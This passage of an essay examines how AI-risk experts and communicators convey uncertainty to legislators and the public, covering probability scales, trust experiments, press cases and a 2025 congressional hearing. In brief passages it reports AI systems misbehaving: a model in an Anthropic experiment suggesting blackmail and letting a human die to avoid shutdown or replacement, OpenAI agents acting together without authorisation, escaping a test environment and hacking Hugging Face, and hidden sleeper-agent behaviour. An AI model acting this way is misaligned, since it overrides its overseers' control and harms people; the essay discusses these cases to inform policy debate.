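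MIRI's Malo Bourgon told senators in a written statement that then-current AI systems posed no existential threat, but that there was a "significant chance" that systems in the near future would. The statement clearly separates the observation from the forecast, but a "significant chance" could mean 5% or 60%. Bourgon also wrote that human extinction was the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, a condition that a staffer could easily drop when repeating the claim.

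### When a speculative risk justifies action

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is an answer to a lawmaker who might reasonably ask why anyone should legislate about a speculation. Price was replying mainly to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

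Price points out that society already sets the burden of proof according to how bad a mistake would be. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending one home who is could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For a risk to the whole species, he suggests we should demand at least the safety of commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

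Suppose, for illustration, that an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening, and that a shutdown power would cost $1 billion and halve that chance. The expected saving is 1% × ½ × $1 trillion, or $5 billion, which is five times the cost. The power pays for itself as long as the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, so a minister who is 99% sure there will be no disaster should still support it.

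If the expert's honest range is 0.1% to 5%, however, the expected saving is between $500 million and $25 billion. At the bottom of that range, the power isn't worth its cost. The expert should say so, because a lawmaker who sees only the favourable figure can't tell how uncertain the estimate is.

This reasoning is easy to abuse. An advocate can raise the assumed loss until the probability hardly matters. If the loss is $10,000 trillion, because it includes future generations, a one-in-a-million chance gives the same $5 billion. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of an unprecedented event from a one-in-a-billion chance, which would give only $5 million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth handing over a wallet.

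Price accepts the objection as reasonable, but replies that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny. A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), gives some support for this. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. That 5% measures opinion, though, and some respondents may have picked a small round number because they felt unable to rule the outcome out.

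Price goes further and recommends scepticism towards people who are overly dismissive of the risk, even if they are experts. This seems a good rule for deciding whether to investigate a risk, since investigating takes few resources. It is more dangerous as a rule for choosing policies, because it gives advocates a reason to discount any expert who disagrees with them. Expensive policies can also do serious harm, and in those cases neither side has an obvious claim to a lower standard of evidence.

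Another abuse is to cite the size of the risk without asking whether the policy works. If the shutdown power reduced the risk by a hundredth instead of a half, the expected saving would be $100 million, a tenth of what the power costs. Opponents can do the same kind of sum. A company lobbyist might claim a 1% chance that an enemy uses the shutdown power to cause a blackout costing $500 billion, an expected loss of $5 billion, which would cancel the whole benefit of halving the risk. The claim may be silly, but the advocates can't dismiss it just because it is speculative.

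### Probability scales

Some institutions have replaced vague words with fixed scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%) to "virtually certain" (over 99%). It separately rates its confidence in a finding, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. An AI expert could likewise give a 10% chance of losing control and say that they have low confidence in that figure.

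Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and past records show that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is, whatever the forecast. AI experts have no such record for loss of control, which is a good reason to have low confidence in even a carefully calculated number.

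US Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) requires analysts to separate what their sources show from their own assumptions and judgements, and to state probability and confidence in different sentences. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) show in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that the American probability scale differs from the British one. The last column gives the ranges they derived from what ordinary Americans took each phrase to mean.

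| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence | American public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5–20% | Under 10% | 0–15% |

An American analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", and the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". An AI expert who uses one of these scales should say which one.

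The meaning of a numerical probability isn't always clear. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, the philosopher Corey Dethier (2023) notes that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two incompatible kinds of statistics. He concludes that the likelihoods express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method or other. Climate scientists have this difficulty even with over a century of temperature records, so an AI expert's estimate of 10% deserves more caution still.

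The *International AI Safety Report* discusses loss of control in prose rather than rating it on a fixed scale. It describes what current systems can do, and then how widely experts disagree about the future. This avoids false precision, but a busy staffer can't easily condense it into a single line of notes.

### How readers understand probability words

Experiments suggest that a scale helps only if people see the numbers as they read. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences, mostly quoted directly from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the scientists meant. One group had no guidance, another could look up the IPCC's table, and two more saw a range of numbers beside each phrase.

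To agree fully with the IPCC about "very likely", a reader had to give a range entirely above 90%. Only 3% of the people without guidance did so, and 6% of those who had the table. This is a strict test, but readers' best estimates also often fell outside the IPCC's ranges, always toward 50%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results, from almost 11,000 responses. The drift towards 50% appeared in all 25 samples. Printing the range next to the phrase roughly doubled the share of estimates that fell within it, from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely", but most estimates still fell outside it.

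Scales based on ordinary usage did better. Ho and colleagues found that British readers' estimates fell within the ranges in the last column of the table half the time, compared with 27% for the IPCC's ranges. Part of this improvement arises because an estimate is more likely to fall within a range 25 points wide than one 10 points wide.

An expert who says "unlikely" and means 5% will therefore often leave the listener thinking of 20% or 30%. This error helps an advocate who is warning about an unlikely disaster, which is a good reason to give the number as well.

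But the word "unlikely" can also make a warning less believable. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) explains that such words direct readers to reasons the event won't happen. The University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) reports that a study of more than 4,000 UK residents found that the IPCC's wording for low probabilities could make scientists seem divided and their predictions seem extreme or implausible. So a listener might overestimate the probability and still dismiss the claim. "There is a small chance that" may be a better opening because it prompts the listener to think about how the event could happen.

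None of these experiments tested the word "speculative". The word has no number attached and, like "unlikely", probably makes people think of reasons for doubt. An advocate who says "nobody has observed this yet, and I'd put it at about 10%" avoids both problems.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

The communicator may worry that admitting uncertainty will make the pair look weak. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others saw the estimate with either a range or a statement that it was somewhat uncertain and might be higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust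 on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Estimate only | With a range | With a statement in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range did not clearly lower trust, while the vague statement lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point. Across the first four experiments, trust in the number fell by 0.55 standard deviations with the verbal statement and by 0.15 with the range. Trust in the source fell less, by 0.21 with the verbal statement and almost not at all with the range. Adding the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, apparently because readers didn't notice that it meant anything.

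In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw a rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much. In an experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration reacted to uncertainty much as others did, which is encouraging for a subject as contested as AI.

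AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concludes in its *Paper Summary* that it is "fine" to express uncertainty in numbers when talking to the public. That may be true, but the experiments concerned facts about the past and present, with fairly narrow ranges. No statistical office produces forecasts of whether people will lose control of AI, and an honest range might run from 2% to 30%. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), however, describes a study of COVID-19 forecasts in which people who saw future deaths as a range trusted scientists in general less than people who saw a single number.

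The kind of uncertainty also matters. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, distinguish gaps in knowledge, disagreement among experts and margins of error. In the health research they review, scientists who admit gaps in their knowledge usually lose no trust and sometimes gain some. Reporting margins of error mostly does no harm, but people often react badly to disagreement. An AI expert who says only that a view is speculative leaves listeners to guess which kind of uncertainty the expert means, and they may guess disagreement.

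Admitting uncertainty seems to help preserve trust when a claim later proves wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes an online trial in which people first read either a certain or an uncertain announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. When they later learned that it worked less well than announced, trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among people who had read the uncertain version. AI advocates are in a similar position, because the lawmaker they brief this year will see next year whether the prediction came true.

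### Too little labelling and too much

Critch and Krueger treat bad discussion of AI risk as a danger in itself, because people who can't discuss a risk sensibly are unlikely to deal with it. If advocates raise too many alarms that turn out to be unreasonable, people will stop listening to the reasonable ones, which is the "cry wolf" problem. Discussion can also suffer if the subject becomes tied to a political party or reminds everyone of films. An expert who presents a forecast as a finding makes the "cry wolf" problem worse, and also hurts the communicator, who has to ask for the next meeting.

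Too much caution can also mislead. As Critch and Krueger note, Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists may systematically understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama". Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that the IPCC's openness about uncertainty makes its reporting conservative. Understatement can build up, because experts may take their colleagues' toned-down statements at face value and then tone down their own.

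When Orpheus met with staffers in 2023, he cautiously presented loss of control as part of a longer list of dangers. He recalls basing the list on an overview by Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, partly because it combined risks that felt less speculative, such as malicious use, with ones that people had portrayed as more speculative, such as rogue AI. This was tactful, and he couldn't have known how staffers would react to loss of control on its own. But listeners take a risk's place in a list as a sign of its importance, whereas calling it speculative describes the strength of the evidence. A staffer who hears about loss of control after bioweapons and cyberattacks may reasonably assume that the visitor is less worried about it.

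He later changed his mind and now thinks it is more important to explain and emphasise sudden jumps in AI capabilities and AI systems that can automate AI research. He also sees more interest in these subjects than there used to be. It is hard to say whether bluntness would have worked in 2023, since he never tried it on half of the offices for comparison. British parliamentarians have been willing to sign a statement containing the word "extinction", which suggests that advocates can overestimate how easily politicians are scared off.

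Politicians now sometimes raise loss of control themselves. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing at which Representative Jill Tokuda asked about countries losing control of their own advanced AI systems. Such questions make the subject more respectable, but they aren't evidence that the risk is higher, and an expert shouldn't soften the label "speculative" just because a member of Congress has mentioned it.

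New evidence is a good reason to change a label. In 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote that existing AI systems were too limited to pose an existential risk, and an expert could fairly have called any misbehaviour by large groups of AI agents speculative. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents built by OpenAI had communicated and acted together in ways nobody had authorised. An expert can now describe that kind of conduct as observed, although permanent loss of control remains a forecast. Labels can also change in the other direction. An expert who told a staffer in 2023 that something terrible would probably happen within three years should raise that prediction at their next meeting, before the staffer does.

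## The same division of work in front of the press and the public

Unlike lawmakers, newspaper readers and television viewers can't ask about a caveat they don't follow, and the technical expert often isn't there to explain it. When the expert does appear, a journalist or host picks the questions and an editor decides which answers to keep. A forecast will probably lose most or all of its qualifiers before it reaches the public.

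A single quotation can change a story. One AI journalist who encourages safety researchers to talk to the press gives the example of a CNN article about a suicide involving ChatGPT. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told CNN that the companies were all rushing to release products, which connected one death to the race between AI developers. The journalist thinks reporters often wouldn't notice such a connection, or wouldn't feel entitled to draw it themselves. But because the expert doesn't choose which sentence the reporter prints, putting the uncertainty inside the claim ("I think there's about a one in ten chance that...") is safer than putting it in a separate sentence that an editor can cut.

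Editors also decide whom an expert appears beside. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, complains that a new documentary on AI risk puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, as though they had equal standing. Many advocates would reject her ranking of the two, but interviewed experts have little say in such pairings.

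### Experts who speak for themselves

Jan Kulveit, a Czech AI safety researcher, began giving interviews to his country's newspapers, radio, television and podcasts around the time ChatGPT came out. He had no spokesperson and kept some control of the agenda by refusing most requests. Speaking in Czech limited the good he could do, but it also made a clumsy phrase unlikely to spread abroad, so he could experiment.

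Kulveit tries to explain more than to advocate, often by describing a smaller version of the problem. When an interviewer asked whether people could simply shut down a dangerous system, he answered that it is practically impossible to shut down even the New York Stock Exchange, because enough people will always defend it. He is reluctant to describe one particular catastrophe, because the listener will think of a way to prevent it and feel reassured. Instead he compares us to chimpanzees, who can't imagine most of the ways people could threaten them. He is being honest about what he doesn't know, but a sceptic may distrust the comparison because it is so hard to refute.

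Kulveit's technical knowledge was most useful when he had to answer another expert. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had argued that humanity already manages to raise children and regulate corporations, so it could manage AI. Kulveit pointed out that this was an analogy, not a result from machine learning, and that readers could judge it for themselves. A spokesperson without technical training would have found it harder to say which of LeCun's claims rested on his expertise. Kulveit considers his experience with the press generally positive, but he has no measurements of what audiences took from it.

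On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million in two days. More senior people than Coxon had given much the same warning, so seniority can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg mainly credits the timing, because most Americans had turned against new data centres earlier in the year. He also notes that online attention can snowball for nearly arbitrary reasons, which makes the number of views poor evidence that a warning is true or well put.

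Coxon got the public's attention but didn't ask the public to do anything. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that Coxon named no project to stop, law to pass or specific case of negligence. Coxon appealed mainly to other researchers. A friend of Forlini's who covers the arts asked him what to do about the coming apocalypse, and she could find no answer in Coxon's post. A communicator would probably have insisted on a specific request before the media tour began. But Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares, which nobody else could have done for him. Forlini adds that Coxon's lack of detail may make it easier for other researchers to speak up, because they won't feel that they have to prove everything.

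### The spokesperson CAIS hired

In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) instead hired a professional as its national spokesperson. *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* introduces him as an award-winning journalist who had become alarmed after reading about AI risk. His podcast, *For Humanity*, had gained over 150,000 YouTube subscribers since late 2023. He would give interviews, start more podcasts, and run advertising and community campaigns, while CAIS continued its research.

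Sherman was much blunter than Kulveit, who would rather talk about losing control of the future than tell people that their children will die. In CAIS's announcement, Sherman said that extinction meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

Sherman didn't stay at CAIS long. Citing a tweet, Effective Altruism Forum user dirk wrote that CAIS had fired him for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood the risk. That reason is second-hand. One forum user who had read CAIS's statement thought it meant either that CAIS was giving in to pressure or that it hadn't known he would say such things. The exact date of the firing is unclear, but forum users still called him a recent hire, and by late November 2025 he was running another organisation, the AI Risk Network, so the job lasted about six months at most.

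Sherman's defenders on the forum argued that he had predicted violence, not called for it, and that critics had taken clips from many hours of talk. Another user replied that a public speaker's audience includes unwell people who may hear such a prediction as encouragement. A third thought that people should be free to say what Sherman said, but perhaps not while working for a group that needs allies to pass a law. This is a difficulty for the team model, because an expert can correct a communicator's overstatement during a meeting, but an overstatement on a podcast can damage colleagues' access to lawmakers before any of them has heard the episode.

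CAIS could have learned about Sherman's style beforehand. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by a longstanding critic of the movement, describes an October 2024 episode called "Go to Jail to Stop AI", in which Sherman interviewed a protester who had blocked OpenAI's doors. Sherman later removed the episode, and in November 2025 he publicly begged the same protester not to do anything violent.

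By spring 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was advertising for a Head of Public Engagement in its *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. In June it gave the post to Rochelle Nadhiri, who had run communications at Robinhood, a share-trading company (Center for AI Safety, 2026). She oversees media relations and turns research into stories for people outside the field. CAIS doesn't describe her as its spokesperson, so she may prepare other people for interviews more often than she gives them.

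### MIRI's two teams

MIRI divided the work between its communications and technical governance teams. After MIRI made communications a priority in 2024, a member of the communications team explained the arrangement in reply to a reader's questions. The communications team would write for policymakers, their staff and advisers with national security experience, and would also try to reach intelligent general readers, but it would mostly leave others to get the material to officials. Questions about meeting policymakers, helping with legislation and working out how an international agreement would function went to the technical governance team.

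This is nearly the reverse of the team model, since the technical people dealt with officials and the communicators worked on the text. The reader worried that writers who don't meet their audience won't find out which points confuse it. MIRI was recruiting test readers for this reason, but test readers can't interrupt the way a staffer can.

MIRI has since become more visible to the public. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and Soares gives talks about it himself.

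### Two people on a stage

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group best known for criticising social media, gave a joint talk called *The AI Dilemma* in 2023. Two speakers who have the stage to themselves can set their own agenda and take as long as an explanation needs. But both had made their names in technology design, not AI research, so the talk was closer to two communicators citing authorities than to a spokesperson paired with an expert.

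A talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 is a better example. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works on science education in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes using objections collected from colleagues. Kestin asked, for instance, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

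Of roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the survey both before and after. They gave the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the people who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
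|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The change in the expert row comes from only two people. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title, and was already far more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt obliged to report more concern after listening to Soares for an hour. The survey does suggest that an expert can spend more time facing objections in public than speaking unopposed and still leave newcomers more worried. Nobody knows whether Soares would have done better or worse without Kestin.

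### Borrowing someone else's audience

Many advocates now pay or train people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

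Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer, founded a research group to show how AI can evade human control. He later decided there was plenty of research but too few people to explain it. In April 2026 he was advising creators at the end of an eight-week fellowship that required them to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. Some of the creators had previously made videos about romance novels or climate change.

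A sponsored communicator has far more independence than a colleague in a meeting would have. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme that got 1.8 million views, but Green leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". That makes him unlikely to exaggerate the danger, but also an odd choice to defend claims about it.

Other creators have stronger reasons to exaggerate. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then got 10 million views. He based the change on a detail in Anthropic's paper, but a title can't explain how the experimenters set up the test. A technical expert with a veto would probably have kept "blackmail" and lost most of the audience.

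### Experts and influencers

A ControlAI staff member who used to be a physicist in technical AI safety argues that experts shouldn't imitate the creators. In his view, audiences treat a public figure as either an influencer or a professional. People follow influencers partly for their opinions, including political ones, but listen to professionals for their knowledge. A professional can therefore say that a question is outside their expertise and lose nothing by it, but a politician can't, because voters expect politicians to have a position on everything.

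He thinks an expert who posts about an unrelated political dispute makes a terrible trade. People on the other side stop listening, and the post changes few minds about the dispute because people already get their opinions on it from someone else. AI companies can also quote the post to discredit everyone who gives the same warning. He cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton made political remarks to the host, Bernie Sanders. Sanders probably agreed with them, but he kept bringing Hinton back to AI, as a good communicator does for an expert.

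The replies were mixed. One commenter argued that supposedly neutral experts have lost much of their influence, and that audiences guess their politics anyway. On this view, a doctor should say that outdoor gatherings carry some risk of infection, and then say separately that a particular protest is worth the risk. This is much like labelling a technical view speculative. Another commenter thought that science communicators had already tried professionalism on climate change and vaccines, and failed.

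Someone else suggested that some experts join each political side, so every audience would have one it trusted. The physicist replied that an expert is often the first informed person a listener hears on AI, so the listener won't be comparing several experts. He would rather recruit existing influencers with different politics and keep the experts neutral. His advice seems sensible for an expert who also briefs lawmakers from several parties. It is less obviously right for one who only talks to the public, and none of the participants had experimental evidence.

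### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No published experiment seems to have given people an identical warning about AI catastrophe and changed only the person giving it. The nearest one is about AI and the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI's environmental effects, a negative one, or nothing. Some readers saw the text attributed to a scientist and others to a news outlet. They then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The table shows the change compared with people who read nothing:

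| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content had a large effect, but changing the messenger made almost no difference. The messenger had a clear effect on only one of the other outcomes, whether people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and that could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2019 home heating experiment, in which four kinds of messenger did equally well but the framing had a substantial effect.

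This is weak evidence against using well-known experts. The news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so readers in both groups could credit the scientists. The readers also didn't see a face or hear a voice, and an unnamed scientist explaining electricity use is very different from a Nobel laureate saying that his life's work might kill everyone.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a seemingly closer experiment, in which AI experts were randomly assigned to read a passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. The author and the argument changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused a difference between the groups.

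Surveys of trust give some reason to prefer experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults in which university researchers were among the people most trusted for guidance on AI safety, though one in five respondents trusted nobody. Respondents mostly got their information about AI from social media, traditional news and science communicators. A trusted researcher may therefore still need a creator or a journalist to reach them. Respondents who scored low on a quiz about AI's abilities trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers, so the same spokesperson won't suit everyone.

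Surveys have found that women support AI regulation and a pause more than men do. Some advocates worry that the public dismisses AI risk because so many of the people warning about it are nerdy white men, but if so, we might expect women to care less than men.

There is more research on what to say than on who should say it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people without varying the messenger. Messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, quoted in Transformer, says that people's preference for everyday worries "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

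Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that warnings about extinction may be more persuasive with a good example. In July 2026 the research firm played focus groups a script that cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to justify concern about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August new groups instead heard how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Both liberals and conservatives in these groups found catastrophic risks plausible.

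Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, so this isn't a clean comparison either. But it is a warning to spokespeople who rely on lists of famous signatories, at least when some of those signatories run AI companies. Spokespeople also need an expert more when they cite the incident than when they cite a list, because someone has to know what the agents did. Otherwise, people will soon take "escaped" to mean that the agents are still at large.

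Some critics object to message testing altogether, because a campaign can use it to find whatever turns people against AI. Advocates who fear extinction but talk about jobs because jobs test better invite this criticism, even if they worry about both. A journalist may well ask the expert which risk led them to the work, and the answer should match what the spokesperson has been saying.

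## How the division of labour goes wrong, and the remedies

The communicator repeats the expert's claims to people the expert never meets, and has a reason to leave out any claim that might keep the pair from getting another meeting. Some of the failures described below are on the public record, and others are mostly worries that advocates have about each other.

### Distortion

Suppose an expert says that AI systems might soon be able to carry out a large cyberattack alone. The communicator tells a staffer, the staffer tells the legislator, and the legislator tells a colleague. If each of them keeps the word "might" 80% of the time, the colleague hears it about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the expert tells the staffer directly, there are only two retellings, and the colleague hears it 64% of the time. These numbers are invented, but bringing the expert along probably solves only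 part of the problem, because most of the retelling happens after the meeting. Wording that each person remembers 95% of the time would help more, since the colleague would then hear the qualifier about 86% of the time even after three retellings.

Qualifiers can disappear within a single morning, as several examples show in the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the official transcript of a hearing on 25 June 2025. The committee questioned three witnesses about AI and competition with China. One of them, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, called chip smuggling "perhaps one of the most critical national security issues of our time". Representative Johnson later told Beall that he had called the AI race the most important national security challenge of our time, and then repeated this to another witness. Johnson's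 version dropped "perhaps" and "one of" and replaced chip smuggling with the AI race. He may have been thinking of Beall's written statement, but Beall, who was sitting in front of him, didn't correct him.

Experts also drop qualifications from their own claims. In his opening statement, Beall cited a study's estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips to China in a year. When he mentioned the study again, he said "over 100,000" and no longer called the figure an estimate.

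A politician can also press a witness to drop a qualifier. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, about an experiment in which an AI named Alex let a human die to avoid being replaced. Clark explained that Anthropic puts its models in extreme scenarios and that they sometimes do things the company then has to study. Krishnamoorthi asked whether that meant yes, and Clark said "Correct". Krishnamoorthi added "in this case", but a viewer who tuned in late could easily have thought an AI had killed someone.

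Most qualifiers weaken a claim, so leaving them out usually makes the claim more alarming. Advocates can therefore seem to exaggerate even when the people passing on their message have only forgotten the qualifiers.

Communicators cause a different kind of distortion when they make claims about subjects they don't know well. The forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* describes an advocacy group whose web page claimed that bad actors would more likely than not use AI to hack literally everything, shut down the internet and make society collapse. The writer thought any cybersecurity expert would reject this, because defenders can use the same AI to fix flaws first and criminals have little reason to shut down the internet. The group changed the page after the writer contacted it, though the writer admits to not being a cybersecurity expert either. OpenAI's agents have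 since broken into Hugging Face, so AI hacking is no longer hypothetical, but this is far from showing that society will probably collapse.

A short explanation can be as cautious as a long one, though communicators can fairly say that every explanation for beginners leaves something out and that nobody would listen to one with all the qualifiers. The expert should write the one-sentence version of each main claim, since the staffer will write it if the expert doesn't.

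### Softening the message to protect access

A communicator who has spent months winning an office's trust doesn't want to lose it because the expert predicted the end of the world. This can affect what the expert says even if nobody gives an order. Orpheus recalls that the AI policy community in Washington discouraged him and his peers from "high-directness advocacy", by which he mainly means telling people what you believe rather than what they will receive well. He thinks this culture considerably slowed new policy work. He also accepts that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were fully direct.

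Clark's June 2025 testimony is an example that anyone can check. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a post on his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Clark with many helpful statements but complains that he constantly "pulled back from the brink" and held back key information. Clark works for an AI company, so he isn't a typical spokesperson for advocates, but he also had to warn politicians without putting them off. The table compares Mowshowitz's main complaints with the transcript.

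| Complaint | What Clark told the committee | Is it fair? |
|---|---|---|
| He reassured people who should worry | "You shouldn't be worried" about the blackmail experiment, because companies do such research and publish it | Yes. Publishing a problem doesn't solve it |
| He didn't support compulsory testing | It was too early, because the tests had to come first, ideally within a year | Mostly, though he gave a reason |
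| He avoided the subject of mass unemployment | Companies should share data on jobs. Asked for other ideas, he said to start with data | Yes |
| He hid how bad Anthropic knows things are | Powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Models had attempted blackmail, and hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour is very hard to find | Not shown |

The reassurance didn't work on Representative Neal Dunn, who had asked whether he should worry. He replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

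Clark's answer about testing looks worse given his own dates. If the tests were ready in June 2026, a year after the hearing, and powerful AI arrived between the end of 2026 and early 2027, Congress would have had six to nine months to debate, pass and start enforcing a testing law. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), Clark also notes that some risks are difficult to test for and, strangely, concludes that this shows a need for trust in AI developers. A legislator could just as reasonably conclude that developers need closer supervision.

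Mowshowitz points out that Clark's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Three committee members asked Clark about jobs or job losses, but he never mentioned the prediction. In reply to the last of them, Beall said he worried that people would become unemployable, not just unemployed.

The most serious charge is that Anthropic knows things are worse than the public realizes and hides it, but this charge has the least support. Mowshowitz doesn't say what the hidden information is, and Clark's opening statement included both the blackmail experiment and the short timeline. Mowshowitz also made errors because he worked from a video. He calls Representative Ro Khanna "Conner" and presents Khanna's follow-up questions as part of Clark's answer.

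Legislators can also leave the difficult subject until last. Representative Jill Tokuda asked about budgets and energy first, and when she got to loss of control, she only had time to request written answers. Clark's *Questions for the Record* (2025), written that September, contains answers to two other members but none to her.

Softening the message could also produce the wrong laws. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* describes a hypothetical law that deals only with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) and bioweapons. AI companies would spend billions on fixing both while continuing to build more powerful systems. The advocates would then have to return to the same politicians and explain that they had been worried about extinction all along. The writer has since changed their mind about some of this, and no such law exists to test the argument.

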